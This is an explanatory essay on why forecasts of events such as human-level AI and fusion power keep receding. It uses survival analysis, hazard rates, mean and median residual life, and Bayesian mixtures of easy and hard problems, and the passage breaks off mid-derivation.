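# Forecast creep: what it means when experts keep saying an event is N years away

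## What "twenty years away" can mean

In forecast creep, the predicted date of an event moves later as time passes and the event doesn't happen. It occurs wherever experts have spent decades expecting something that hasn't come yet. It has a bad reputation because someone who said in 1990 that an invention was twenty years away, and says so again in 2010, seems to have been wrong and not learned from it.

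The standard examples are human-level machine intelligence and fusion power. Bostrom (2014) reports in *Superintelligence* that people in the 1940s often expected machines with human-level intelligence in about twenty years, and that the expected date had since slipped by a year every year. In *Fusion power's future*, the plasma physicist Turchi (2022) repeats the old joke that fusion power is 30 years away and always will be.

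A forecaster can be right to repeat the same forecast, though. If a kind of radioactive atom lasts 20 years on average, a physicist will expect a single intact atom to last 20 more years. If it is still intact 20 years later, the physicist should expect another 20, because age doesn't make the atom more likely to decay. Other sound forecasts get shorter as the years pass, and a few should get longer. Which of these should happen depends on how the forecaster first spread the probability over future years, and "twenty years away" leaves out nearly all of that.

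### One number from a whole distribution

Anyone who calls an event N years away has, at least implicitly, a probability distribution over arrival times, with a little probability on next year, more on the 2040s, and perhaps some on the next century. "Twenty years" is one number from that distribution, and people pick different ones. The post *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* (2026) came from its author's confusion about this. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches human ability in all areas, and a "timeline" is a forecast of when it will arrive.

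The author guesses that most people who say "twenty years away" mean the median, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. The evidence is that several well-known sources of forecasts, including the prediction site Metaculus and the research group Epoch AI, define their figures that way. This is decent evidence about published forecasts but weaker evidence about conversation, where, as the author allows, people may have no particular measure in mind. The author had first assumed that people meant the mean, the probability-weighted average of all possible arrival times. But the mean is infinite or undefined if the speaker gives any probability to AGI never arriving, unless it is taken only over the cases in which AGI does arrive. One commenter under the post thinks in terms of the mode, the single most likely time, and adds that this tends to make timelines sound shorter.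 A cautious speaker may instead mean a date by which the event will almost certainly have happened, with a probability of, say, 90%.

These readings can differ by decades. Suppose an event has about a 5% chance of happening each year until it occurs. The mean arrival time is 20 years. The median is about 14 years, because a small number of very long waits raise the mean without affecting the median. The chance that the event has happened reaches 90% only after about 46 years. The most likely single year is the next one, since the event can happen in a later year only if it hasn't happened in any year before. A forecaster with exactly these beliefs could honestly answer "next year", "14 years", "20 years" or "46 years".

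Real forecasts show the same spread. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a 2014 set of notes for readers of Bostrom's book, lists the median answers that AI researchers gave in a group of surveys: a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Counted from 2014, human-level AI was 8, 26 or 61 years away, depending on the probability chosen. A researcher who gave it a 10% chance by 2022 was not proved wrong when that year passed without it.

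In *Broad timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) discusses a more recent case. Daniel Kokotajlo, well known as an advocate of short timelines, has published his full probability distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. The long tail beyond 2050 must make the mean later than the median. Ord objects to summarizing this distribution as "4 years" because almost everyone would hear "between 3 and 5 years".

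Ord also thinks most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened, though academics may hope the public will take it as a median. If so, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who names medians will face complaints half the time. Kokotajlo and several others meant their scenario *AI 2027* as an illustration, but many news outlets reported it as a sharp prediction, so Ord expects such complaints in 2027.

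None of these numbers means much until the speaker has also specified the event. A 2005 history of the American fusion programme contained two figures for fusion, 20 years to the first demonstration plant and 70 years to a commercial one. With AI, the boundary is blurred. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can see plainly from below even though they cannot agree on the step at which they entered it. He therefore forecasts the point at which AI brings changes on the scale of a civilisation, a threshold he thinks matters for planning. A commenter objected that people will argue for years about whether AI has crossed that line too. Ord granted the vagueness but replied that a crisper definition would measure something he cares about less. Both have a point. The practical danger for forecast creep is that a date can move because the forecaster has changed the event, even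 if their view of the pace of progress has stayed the same.

### Survival, hazard and remaining time

Working out how a forecast should move requires a few tools from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that actuaries use to study human lifespans and engineers use to study how long machine parts last. Here the forecast event, such as a working fusion plant, takes the place of the death, and the wait for it takes the place of the lifespan.

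The arrival time, T, is the moment at which the event happens, counted from the first forecast. The survival function gives, for each time t, the probability that the event has not happened by then; it starts at 1 and falls. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. If one adds up the hazard rate over all the time waited, the total is the cumulative hazard. The mean remaining time is the expected further wait, given that the event has not happened by time t. The forecast date is the present time plus the mean remaining time, or plus the median where the speaker prefers medians. In symbols:

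| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Survival function | S(t) = Pr(T > t) |
| Hazard rate | h(t) = f(t) / S(t), where f(t) is the probability density of arrival at time t |
| Cumulative hazard | H(t) = the integral of h from 0 to t, so that S(t) = e^(−H(t)) |
| Mean remaining time | m(t) = (the integral of S from t to infinity) / S(t) |
| Forecast date | t + m(t) |

In *The Lindy Effect*, an earlier paper on why things that have lasted long tend to last longer, Ord (2023) points out that either the survival function or the hazard rate alone determines the whole distribution. A forecaster who states the hazard rate for every future year has therefore specified the full distribution, including its median, mean and tail.

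*On Representing the Mean Residual Life in Terms of the Failure Rate* starts from the definition of m(t) as the expected value of T − t given that T is greater than t. To get from this definition to the integral formula, we can divide the time after t into short intervals. Each interval adds its length to the wait if the wait lasts through it, and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds its length times the probability that the wait lasts that long. These contributions sum to the integral of S. Dividing by S(t) restricts the calculation to cases in which the event has not happened by time t, the only ones still possible for a forecaster at that time. Statisticians use this form of the formula for quite different kinds of waiting. *Transmuted logistic-exponential distribution* (2026), for instance, applies its methods to deaths from infectious disease.

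In *Limiting Behaviour of the Mean Residual Life*, Bradley reports Muth's 1977 remark that the hazard rate depends only on the present instant, while the mean remaining time depends on the complete future. Two forecasters can agree that fusion has a 5% chance this year and still differ by decades over the mean remaining time if one of them believes the easy routes will run out by 2040.

The median remaining time is the extra wait q after which the survival function will have fallen to half its present value, so that S(t + q) = S(t) / 2. *reslife* (2023), which describes a software package for such calculations, notes that the median is fairly easy to compute, while the mean can be hard because it requires an integral. The mean is also more sensitive to the longest waits. A forecaster who decides that the worst cases will take 300 years instead of 100 has to raise the mean but not the median.

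### A four-year example

For example, suppose an event is certain to happen within four years and is equally likely to happen in each of them. For simplicity, assume it can happen only at the end of a year. The possible waits are then 1, 2, 3 and 4 years, each with a probability of one quarter, so the mean wait is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 4 = 2.5 years.

After one year without the event, the forecaster rules out the first possibility. Nothing has happened to favour any of the remaining three, so each now has a probability of one third. The waits from this point are 1, 2 and 3 years, with a mean of 2 years. The formula gives the same answer when a sum replaces the integral. The survival function is 1, 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4 at the start of the four years, and these values add up to 2.5. After the first year, the remaining values of 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4 add up to 1.5, and dividing by the 3/4 probability that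 the event didn't happen in that year gives 2.

| Empty years so far | Chance of the event in the next year | Mean remaining time | Forecast date, in years from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The forecaster in this example knows the distribution perfectly and makes no errors, but the forecast date still moves half a year later with every year that passes without the event. Each such year rules out the earliest possible arrival date, so the average of the remaining dates is later.

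### Distance and date

Judging a series of forecasts requires distinguishing the distance (how many years are left) from the date (the calendar year in which those years run out). In the four-year example, the distance shrinks while the date moves later. A supporter could cite the shrinking distance as progress and a critic could cite the later date as failure, even though the forecast is faultless.

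The argument over fusion is somewhat like this. Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, gathered 45 publications from the mid-1980s to 2022 and fitted curves to the number of years each one mentioned. By their estimate, fusion was 19.3 years away in 1993, 28.3 in 2003, 27.8 in 2013 and 17.8 in 2023. In Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always 10 Years Away?*, Takeda, who is also chief strategist at a fusion start-up, cites the fall from 28.3 to 17.8 as progress. The four estimates correspond to arrival dates of about 2012, 2031, 2041 and 2041. Between 2003 and 2013, the expected date slipped by nine and a half years even though the distance shrank by half a year, and it stopped slipping only in the last decade. The figures are rough, because the reviewers counted an article that merely repeated the joke about fusion as a forecast.

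The slip rate is the number of years the forecast date moves later for each year that passes without the event. At a slip rate of zero, the date stays fixed and the distance falls by a year every year. In the four-year example, the rate is one half. Bostrom's account of AI, in which the date recedes by one year per year, describes a slip rate of one, at which the distance never changes. Turchi recalls from his 60 years around fusion research that the reactor was 10 years away when the programmes were 10 years old, 20 years away when they were 20, and 30 years away when they were 30. That is a slip rate of two, so the distance grows by a year every year. This figure rests on one man's memory of many briefings, not on a count.

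Whether a given slip rate is reasonable depends on the distribution behind the original forecast. If we stretch the four-year example so that the event is equally likely at any moment in the next 40 years, the mean wait is 20 years, the same as for the atom. After 20 years in which neither event has happened, the atom's expected decay is still 20 years away, but the other event's expected date is only 10 years away. A forecaster who still said "twenty years" for that event would be making a mistake.

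### Three verdicts

When experts say an event is 20 years away and say the same thing 20 years later, three conclusions are worth testing, and each places the fault, if there is one, somewhere different. Critics tend to jump to one of them, that the experts were too optimistic.

**The forecast was too early given what was known.** On this reading, the experts ignored or underweighted evidence available at the time that should have led them to a later date. The mistake was in their original probability distribution, and someone could in principle have pointed it out on the day of the forecast.

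**The problem proved harder than average, but within the stated range.** In this case the experts made no mistake. If an event has a constant chance of about 5% a year, the average wait is 20 years, but there is a 37% chance that it won't happen in the first 20 years, so a longer wait is unremarkable.

**The forecaster failed to learn from the wait.** The original forecast may have been sound, but the forecaster did not use the evidence from the years that passed without the event. An example is repeating "twenty years" about the event that had to happen within 40. Bostrom suggests this habit could form unintentionally, because twenty years is near enough to attract attention and far enough off to allow for breakthroughs that nobody can yet describe. It may also be close to what remains of a typical forecaster's career, so few forecasters have to answer for the result.

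The verdicts can overlap, since a forecaster may start with too early a date and then fail to learn. They are also hard for an outsider to tell apart. Bostrom's main explanation for the slow progress of AI is that the technical difficulties proved greater than the pioneers foresaw. The pioneers were too optimistic if they had good reason to expect such difficulties, but not if they had allowed a fair probability that the problem would be this hard. We can't tell which is true from a forecast of "twenty years" without a probability distribution.

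## How far a forecast date should slip when nothing happens

A forecaster's full distribution lets us work out how far the forecast date should move for each year that passes without the event. Life expectancy moves like the date in the four-year example. A girl born in Britain can expect to live to about 81, but a British woman of 65 can expect to live to about 85, because she has outlived the people who died young.

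### Deriving the slip rate

The mean remaining time is m(t) = A(t) / S(t), where S(t) is the survival function and A(t) is its integral from t to infinity. How m(t) changes depends on how A(t) and S(t) change.

1. When t moves forward by a short time dt, the integral loses a strip of width dt and height S(t) from its left edge. So A′(t) = −S(t).
2. The survival function falls at the rate f(t), the probability density of arrival. Since h(t) = f(t) / S(t), this means that S′(t) = −h(t)S(t).
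3. The quotient rule gives m′(t) = [A′(t)S(t) − A(t)S′(t)] / S(t)².
4. Putting in the results of steps 1 and 2 gives m′(t) = [−S(t)² + A(t)h(t)S(t)] / S(t)², which simplifies to h(t)A(t)/S(t) − 1.
5. Since A(t)/S(t) is m(t) itself, **m′(t) = h(t)m(t) − 1**.

The equation is standard, and Bradley cites a 1987 paper by Calabria and Pulcini for it. The −1 is there because after a year of waiting, there is one year less to wait. The other term, h(t)m(t), corrects for having learned that the event didn't happen in the meantime.

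If the event has not happened by time t, the forecast date is t + m(t), where m(t) is the mean remaining time. This date slips at a rate of 1 + (h(t)m(t) − 1) = **h(t)m(t)**, where h(t) is the hazard rate.

Before a short interval dt, the forecaster gives the event a probability of h dt of happening within it. That outcome lies m years before the forecaster's average date for the event. If the interval passes without the event, the forecaster has to remove that outcome from the average, which moves the average later by about hm dt.

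Neither the hazard rate nor the mean remaining time can be negative, so the slip rate can't be either. A forecaster who learns only that the event hasn't happened yet can never have a reason to bring the date forward. The date stays put only while the hazard rate is zero, for instance during the first years of building a plant that nobody could possibly finish in that time. In any other period, the date must move later. (Forecasters also hear other news, such as a successful experiment, and this can bring a date forward. The formula covers the effect of the wait alone.)

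Many forecasts go year by year, which requires a small adjustment to the formula. *Sufficient Conditions for Some Stochastic Orders of Discrete Random Variables* (2026) points out that the hazard rate is a probability in discrete time but not in continuous time. In discrete time, it is the chance that a unit that has lasted until now fails at this step. For yearly steps, the date slips by that year's hazard rate times the mean remaining time at the end of the year. In the four-year example, the slip is 1/4 × 2 = 1/2 in the first year and 1/3 × 1.5 = 1/2 in the second, which matches the half-year steps in the table.

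### Slip rates below, at and above one

If today's hazard rate, h, never changed, the mean remaining wait would be 1/h, or 20 years at 5% a year. The slip rate is therefore the wait the forecaster expects divided by 1/h.

Suppose three forecasters all give a mean of 20 years but disagree about the current hazard rate. The first puts it at 2.5% a year. The wait would average 40 years at that rate, so this forecaster must expect the rate to rise, and the date slips by half a year per year. The second puts it at 5%, and the date slips by one year per year. The third puts it at 10%, which would imply an average wait of only 10 years if it lasted. This forecaster must expect the rate to fall, perhaps because the most promising approach will soon either work or fail, and the date slips by two years per year.

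The same reasoning covers changing hazard rates. Bradley shows by comparison that if the hazard rate stays at or above some level from now on, the mean remaining time can't exceed what a constant hazard rate at that level would give. If the hazard rate only rises, it never drops below today's level, so m is at most 1/h and the slip rate is at most one. If it only falls, the slip rate is at least one. Kayid (2024), in *Stochastic orders and aging classes based on quantile residual life*, states the rule in reliability engineering terms, with a rising failure rate going with a falling mean remaining life and a falling rate with a rising one.

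A slip rate can also stay above one. In one of Bradley's examples, the mean remaining time grows linearly, m(t) = a + bt, and the hazard rate is (1 + b)/(a + bt). Their product, the slip rate, is 1 + b at every moment. With a = 20 and b = 1, the hazard rate starts at 10% a year, and after 20 years it has halved and the expected wait has doubled to 40 years.

After a very long wait, the slip rate depends on where the hazard rate ends up. If the hazard rate settles at any fixed level above zero, the slip rate tends to one. Someone who thinks research will get steadily better for a few decades and then continue at a constant pace should expect the forecast date to slip slowly at first, then by nearly a year per year if the event still hasn't happened.

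Dividing the slip rate by the mean remaining time gives the hazard rate. *On Representing the Mean Residual Life in Terms of the Failure Rate* calls this step trivial, but it is useful because forecasters rarely publish hazard rates and often repeat how many years away an event is. If a forecaster gives "twenty years" as the mean remaining time every year, and has learned only that the event hasn't happened yet, the forecast implies a hazard rate of 1/20, or 5% a year. Saying that the event has no chance of happening next year would contradict that forecast, because with a hazard rate of zero, next year's answer should be nineteen.

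The fusion dates Turchi recalls from briefings, which have a slip rate of two, are harder to justify. They imply a hazard rate of 20% a year when the programmes were 10 years old and a reactor was forecast to be 10 years away, and about 7% a year when the programmes were 30 years old and the reactor 30 years away. If 20% a year seems much too high for a ten-year-old fusion programme, then waiting alone can't justify how those dates moved. Either the early dates were too early or bad news arrived along the way.

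### Three forecasts of twenty years

The following distributions all have a mean of 20 years at the start. They describe quite different states of knowledge.

The **uniform** case is the four-year example extended to 40 years. The hazard rate is 1/(40 − t), which rises with t, and the mean remaining time is (40 − t)/2. Their product is always one half. After 10 years, the forecaster expects to wait another 15.

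In the **normal** case, the forecaster is fairly sure of the timing. The probability follows a bell curve centred on year 20 with a standard deviation of 5 years, so about two thirds of it lies between years 15 and 25. (Only about 3 in 100,000 falls before the start.) *On Representing the Mean Residual Life in Terms of the Failure Rate* shows that, for this curve, the forecast date equals the original mean plus the variance (the standard deviation squared, here 25) times the current hazard rate. After 10 years without the event, the hazard rate is only about 1.1% a year, so the date has slipped by 25 × 0.011, or 0.3 years, and 10.3 years remain. At year 20, the original forecast date, the hazard rate is about 16% a year and the date has slipped by 4.0 years, so the forecaster now expects the event in another 4.0 years.

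The **exponential** case is that of the radioactive atom, with a hazard rate of 5% a year and a slip rate of one throughout.

| Years without the event | Uniform: years left | Uniform: slip rate | Normal: years left | Normal: slip rate | Exponential: years left | Exponential: slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.0 | 20 | 1 |
| 10 | 15 | 0.5 | 10.3 | 0.1 | 20 | 1 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 20 | 1 |
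| 30 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 20 | 1 |

After 20 years without the event, then, a forecaster who began with "twenty years" might rightly say 10, 4 or 20.

The normal case also shows that a slip rate can change over time. For the first ten years the date hardly moves, because the forecaster never thought the event likely to come that early and learns almost nothing when it doesn't. Nearly all the slipping happens around and after the expected date. An observer would see a steady date for over a decade and then a series of postponements that look a lot like excuses, although the forecaster is applying the same distribution throughout.

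By year 30, the table puts the event less than two years away. This is correct if the bell curve is correct, but under that curve the chance of waiting so long was only 2%, compared with 25% under the uniform distribution and 22% under the exponential. A sensible forecaster would probably stop trusting the curve, which requires a distribution that allows for an uncertain hazard rate.

### The twenty-sided die

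The memoryless case seems wrong to many people even after they have followed the mathematics. A commenter in an online discussion of AI forecasts used the example of a twenty-sided die to make it more intuitive.

If someone rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1, the expected number of rolls is 20, because each roll has a 1 in 20 chance of success. Failed rolls don't change the die, so the expected number remaining is still 20 after one failure or after sixty, which about one player in 22 will have. It is also 20 just before the successful roll, when only one roll actually remains.

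So the player can predict before starting that their last forecast will be 19 rolls too long. They can't use this knowledge, because they can't tell which forecast is the last until the die has landed. A player who wanted the last forecast to be right could say "one more roll" every time, but they would be wrong on every earlier roll, an average of 19 times per game.

The expected wait for the die does not count down as it does for a train. A countdown requires a hazard rate that rises as the event approaches, and the die has the same chance of success on every roll. This example does not show whether fusion or any other invention resembles the die.

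### Can a rational forecast drift in a predictable direction?

A serious objection is that a forecaster who knows today that next year's date will be later seems to have a reason to move the date today. Otherwise they are keeping a date they already expect to abandon. On this view, a date that drifts steadily later is irrational whatever the distribution, because a rational forecaster would have allowed for the drift in advance.

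The objection relies on a true principle, that a forecaster's expected revision, averaged over everything that might happen, has to be zero. But the forecaster knows only that next year's date will be later *if the event doesn't happen*, and the event might happen.

The die makes the balance easy to check. After k failed rolls, the player expects success on roll k + 20. The next roll has two possible results:

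- With probability 1/20 it succeeds. The date turns out to be roll k + 1, which is 19 rolls earlier than the forecast.
- With probability 19/20 it fails. The forecast becomes roll k + 21, which is 1 roll later.

The expected movement later is 19/20 × 1, and the expected movement earlier is 1/20 × 19. These are equal, so the expected revision is zero.

The argument is much the same in continuous time. During a short time dt, the event happens with probability h dt, and the forecast date then falls from t + m to t, a drop of m. Otherwise, with probability 1 − h dt, the date slips by hm dt. The expected change is therefore (1 − h dt)hm dt − (h dt)m. The hm dt terms cancel, leaving only a term proportional to dt², which becomes negligible as the interval shrinks.

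The balance also holds over long periods. In the uniform case, the event has a 1 in 4 chance of happening in the first ten years. If it does, it happens in year 5 on average, 15 years before the original forecast date of year 20. If it doesn't, the forecast slips 5 years, to year 25. Weighted by their probabilities, both shifts equal 3.75 years, so they cancel out.

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale, meaning that its expected future value, given everything known now, is its present value. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) contains a proof of the key step. The proof counts the event as 0 before it happens and 1 afterwards, and subtracts the hazard accumulated during the wait. If the event hasn't happened by time s, the chance that it happens by a later time t is (F(t) − F(s)) / S(s), where F is the probability of arrival by a given time. The hazard expected to accumulate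 between s and t, counting only the time before the event, is the same, so the difference between the event count and the accumulated hazard is a martingale. At each moment the forecast date changes by −m times the change in this difference, because the date drops by m when the event happens and rises by hm dt when it doesn't.

Herdegen and Herrmann (2015), in *Single Jump Processes and Strict Local Martingales*, study quantities that follow a fixed path until a random time, jump once and then stay constant. A forecast date is one example: it follows t + m(t) until the event happens, then jumps to the actual date and stays there. Herdegen and Herrmann give a formula for where such a quantity must land if its expected change is to be zero. When the arrival time has a density, a quantity following the path F(t) must land at F(t) − F′(t)/h(t). For a forecast date, F(t) = t + m(t) and F′(t) =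 h(t)m(t), so the required landing point is t + m(t) − m(t) = t. This is the time of the event, which is where the forecast date does land.

They mainly study cases where the balance holds over limited periods but fails over the whole wait. This can happen only if the height of the path, multiplied by the probability of still waiting, stays away from zero in the long run. If the forecast date has a finite mean, that product shrinks to zero, so the balance also holds over the whole wait.

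Padding the forecast doesn't stop the date from slipping either. Suppose the player with the die gets tired of postponing and says "25 rolls" instead of 20. The forecast is then five rolls too long on average, and the next failed roll still moves the date one roll later. The drift comes from what the player learns at each roll, so no starting number can remove it.

People get a different impression because postponements are small and frequent, while the large correction that offsets them comes only when the event happens and the forecasts end. Anyone who looks only at events that haven't happened yet will see the postponements without the corrections. This selection bias also affects judgments about how optimistic experts are.

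### When there is other news

The forecaster described so far learns only whether the event has happened, but real forecasters also see experiments succeed and budgets get cut. Herdegen and Herrmann mention a natural extension in which the path before the jump is random and watching it gives information about the arrival time. The forecast date can then move earlier even though the event hasn't happened yet.

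When news arrives, the slip rate still holds on average. Today's forecast date must equal the average of the dates the forecaster might hold after the next short interval. With probability h dt, the event happens in that interval and the date becomes t, which is m years earlier than today's forecast. To balance this, the date must move later by an average of hm dt across all the cases where the event doesn't happen, whether the news is good or bad. Encouraging results can outweigh the slip in a particular year, but a forecaster can't expect them to do so every year.

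A date that doesn't move is therefore somewhat informative. Takeda and his colleagues' estimates for fusion put the arrival date at about 2041 in both 2013 and 2023. If a single careful forecaster had given both dates as means, that forecaster must either have given fusion no real chance of arriving in that decade or have had enough good news to cancel the slip. A careless forecaster might have ignored the wait. The estimates come from many publications, so we can't tell from them which explanation applies.

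### The median date

Many published forecasts are medians, and for these the formula is different. Let M be the current median date, so that the survival function at M is half its value now: S(M) = S(t)/2. As t increases, M has to move to keep this true. Differentiating both sides gives −f(M)M′ = −f(t)/2, so M′ = f(t) / (2f(M)). The density f is the hazard rate times the survival function. Writing both densities this way and replacing S(M) by S(t)/2 leaves

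**M′ = h(t) / h(M).**

For each year that passes without the event, the median date slips by a number of years equal to the current hazard rate divided by the hazard rate at the median date. If the forecaster thinks the event will be twice as likely per year by then, the date slips by half a year. In the exponential case the two hazard rates are equal, so the median slips by a full year and stays about 14 years away. For the normal distribution, the median after 20 years without the event is 3.4 years away, slightly less than the mean of 4.0.

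The formula applies to every percentile, not just the median. Franco-Pereira, Lillo and Romo (2010) use it this way in *Characterization of Bathtub Distributions via Percentile Residual Life Functions* and credit it to a 1993 paper by Launer. The slip rate for a percentile's date is today's hazard rate divided by the hazard rate at that date. In the uniform case, a forecaster's 10% date slips by 0.9 years per year, the median by 0.5 and the 90% date by only 0.1. After 20 years, the 10% date has moved from year 4 to year 22, and the 90% date from year 36 to year 38. The same forecaster could therefore look hopeless if judged by the 10% date and almost perfectly steady if judged by the 90% date.

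The median's slip rate depends on the forecast at only two moments, now and the median date. The mean's slip rate also depends on the longest waits. Suppose a forecaster has a mean of 20 years and a current hazard rate of 5%, and so a slip rate of one. A colleague agrees about everything except the last tenth of the probability, which they place 200 years later. This adds 20 years to the colleague's mean and raises its slip rate to two. Their medians are the same and slip at the same rate. Kayid recommends medians for lifetimes with heavy tails, partly because one very long survivor can distort the mean.

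A disadvantage of the median is that it can hide a real disagreement. It also reveals less than the mean about the forecaster's beliefs. A complete record of mean remaining times determines the hazard rate at every moment, but in Kayid's examples a whole class of distributions can share the same complete record of median remaining times. A forecaster who has always said "twenty years" and meant the median may have had a constant hazard rate of about 3.5% a year, but a varying rate could have produced the same forecasts.

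The time left until the median date can start to shrink while the current hazard rate is still falling, because the median depends on a future hazard rate. Suppose a field is losing funding, so the chance of success falls each year, but the forecaster expects the money to return. The median's slip rate drops below one as soon as the hazard rate at the median date is higher than today's, which happens before funding reaches its lowest point. Franco-Pereira and colleagues report Launer's general result that the percentile remaining time peaks before the hazard rate reaches its minimum.

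A median forecast date can also move later at a steady rate. *The Median Residual Lifetime*, which applies the measure to the length of strikes, identifies a distribution whose median remaining time grows linearly as time passes. The distribution comes from averaging exponential distributions with different hazard rates. A forecaster might do this if they believed that an event had a constant chance each year but didn't know what the chance was.

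## Not knowing the hazard rate: mixtures of easy and hard problems

The physicist with the radioactive atom can keep saying "twenty years" because someone has measured how fast atoms of that kind decay. Nobody has measured the equivalent rate for fusion plants or human-level AI. A forecaster may believe that the chance of success is about the same every year without knowing whether it is 10% or 1%. The forecaster is like someone watching an atom of an unknown isotope. If the atom is still intact after 20 years, it is probably one of the longer-lived kinds, so the observer should expect the remaining wait to be longer than the wait they expected at the start.

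### An easy problem or a hard one

Suppose researchers begin work on a problem that is either easy or hard, and the forecaster can't tell which. An easy problem has a constant hazard rate of 10% a year, so the mean wait is 10 years. A hard one has a constant hazard rate of 1% a year, so the mean wait is 100 years. The forecaster gives "easy" a probability of 8/9 and "hard" 1/9, so the overall mean wait is 8/9 × 10 + 1/9 × 100 = 20 years. The median is only about 8 years, because the problem is probably easy.

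Ten years pass without a solution. An easy problem had a probability of e^(−1), or 0.368, of lasting that long, and a hard one had a probability of e^(−0.1), or 0.905. Bayes' rule tells the forecaster to multiply the starting probability of each hypothesis by the probability it gave to what happened:

- Easy: 8/9 × 0.368 = 0.327
- Hard: 1/9 × 0.905 = 0.101

These add up to 0.428, the probability that the event doesn't happen in the first ten years. Dividing each by that total gives "hard" a new weight of 0.235 and "easy" a new weight of 0.765. The mean remaining time is now 0.765 × 10 + 0.235 × 100, or about 31 years.

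| Years without the event | Weight on "hard" | Hazard rate per year | Mean years left | Slip rate of the mean date | Median years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 9.0% | 20 | 1.8 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 7.9% | 31 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.43 | 6.1% | 49 | 3.0 | 15 |
| 40 | 0.82 | 2.6% | 84 | 2.2 | 50 |

The same calculation is quicker with odds. The odds that the problem is hard start at 1 to 8 and double with every 7.7 years of waiting, so they are even after 23 years. The forecast date slips fastest at that point, by just over three years per year. Later the slip rate falls back towards one year per year, because the forecaster becomes nearly certain that the problem is hard.

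The mean wait is 20 years, not the 1/0.09, or 11 years, that the first hazard rate of 9% would suggest, because the hard case contributes 11 of the 20 years despite its small probability. The hazard rate is an average of the possible rates, while the mean remaining time is an average of their reciprocals. The product of these two averages is the slip rate, and it is always above one unless all the weight is on a single rate. The date must therefore slip by more than a year per year for any forecaster who is sure that the hazard is constant but unsure of its size.

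If the problem is still unsolved after 20 years, the forecast date has moved from year 20 to year 69, a delay of 49 years. The forecaster initially gave this outcome a 21% chance. The other 79% was for a solution within the 20 years, which would have come in about year 7 on average, 13 years ahead of the forecast. Weighted by their probabilities, the 49-year delay and the 13-year gain cancel out, as they must for a rational forecast.

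This makes a constant "twenty years" harder to defend. Repeating it is correct if the hazard rate is known. But a forecaster who started with the easy and hard hypotheses and still said "twenty years" in year 20 would be ignoring most of what they had learned from the wait, unless good news had arrived in the meantime. The AI forecasts Bostrom describes, with a slip rate of one, therefore moved too little for people who didn't know the hazard rate and had no evidence except the wait. An unknown constant hazard rate can produce the slip rate of two in Turchi's fusion dates, though the early hazard rate those dates imply is still hard to believe.

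### Why the average hazard falls

The hazard rate in the table falls even though both possible rates are constant. A simple formula gives how fast it falls, for any number of hypotheses. Let hypothesis i have a constant rate r_i and a starting probability p_i.

1. After a wait of t, the weight on hypothesis i is w_i = p_i e^(−r_i t) / S(t), where the survival function S(t) is the sum of p_i e^(−r_i t) over all the hypotheses.
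2. The forecaster's hazard rate is the weighted average of the possible rates, h = Σ w_i r_i.
3. The top of the fraction in step 1 shrinks at the proportional rate r_i and the bottom at the proportional rate h. So w_i′ = w_i(h − r_i). Hypotheses with above-average rates lose weight and those with below-average rates gain it.
4. Therefore h′ = Σ r_i w_i′ = h Σ w_i r_i − Σ w_i r_i² = h² − Σ w_i r_i².
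5. The average of the squares minus the square of the average is the variance, so **h′ = −Var(r)**.

The average hazard falls at a rate equal to the variance of the hazard across the remaining hypotheses, weighted by their current probabilities. A variance can't be negative, so the average can never rise. In the example, it falls by 0.08 percentage points a year at the start and by 0.2 points a year in year 23, when the forecaster is most unsure which hypothesis is true.

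This result seemed paradoxical to reliability engineers, because a component that neither wears in nor wears out appeared to become safer with age. In *A Bayes Explanation of an Apparent Failure Rate Paradox*, Barlow (1985) pointed out that the predicted failure rate falls with age for any prior distribution over an unknown constant rate. In *A discrete Bayes explanation of a failure-rate paradox*, Rodrigues and Wechsler (1993) gave a simpler version for separate trials, such as rolls of a die with an unknown number of sides.

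Mortgage lenders see the same pattern. When interest rates drop, the borrowers keenest to refinance leave first, so those who remain repay early less and less often, even if no individual borrower has become less keen. Lesniewski (2026), in *Mortgage Burnout and Selection Effects in Heterogeneous Cox Hazard Models*, derives the variance formula for such a pool and compares it to the Price equation, which biologists use to separate the effect of natural selection from other changes in a population. His version also allows each borrower's hazard rate to change, in which case the average hazard changes by the average change in the individual hazard rates, minus their variance.

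That version matters for forecasting because research usually improves. Even if better tools raise the chance of success under every hypothesis, the forecaster's hazard rate will still fall whenever the average improvement is smaller than the variance. In the easy and hard example, the tools would have to add more than 0.08 percentage points a year at the start to make the hazard rate rise, and more than 0.2 points a year by the time the odds are even.

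The speed of the change also depends on how lopsided the forecaster's beliefs are. *Competing Heterogeneities in Vaccine Effectiveness Estimation* (2023) derives the variance result for infections, where the people at highest risk tend to catch the disease first. It then takes the next derivative, which gives the third cumulant, a measure related to skewness. When most of the weight is on a high rate and a little is on a much lower one, this cumulant is negative and the fall in the hazard speeds up. A forecaster who is nearly sure a problem is easy will therefore change their mind slowly at first and faster later.

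### A whole range of rates

Two hypotheses describe a forecaster's uncertainty only crudely. A forecaster is more likely to think that the rate could be anything from 1% to 20% a year, with some values more plausible than others. A gamma distribution, which covers all positive rates, is a convenient way to represent this belief. With a shape of 3 and an inverse scale of 40 years, it is a smooth curve with a single peak, and the probability density of a rate k is proportional to k²e^(−40k). The most likely rate is 5% a year and the average is 3/40, or 7.5%.

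Averaging the survival function e^(−kt) over this distribution gives

**S(t) = (1 + t/40)^(−3).**

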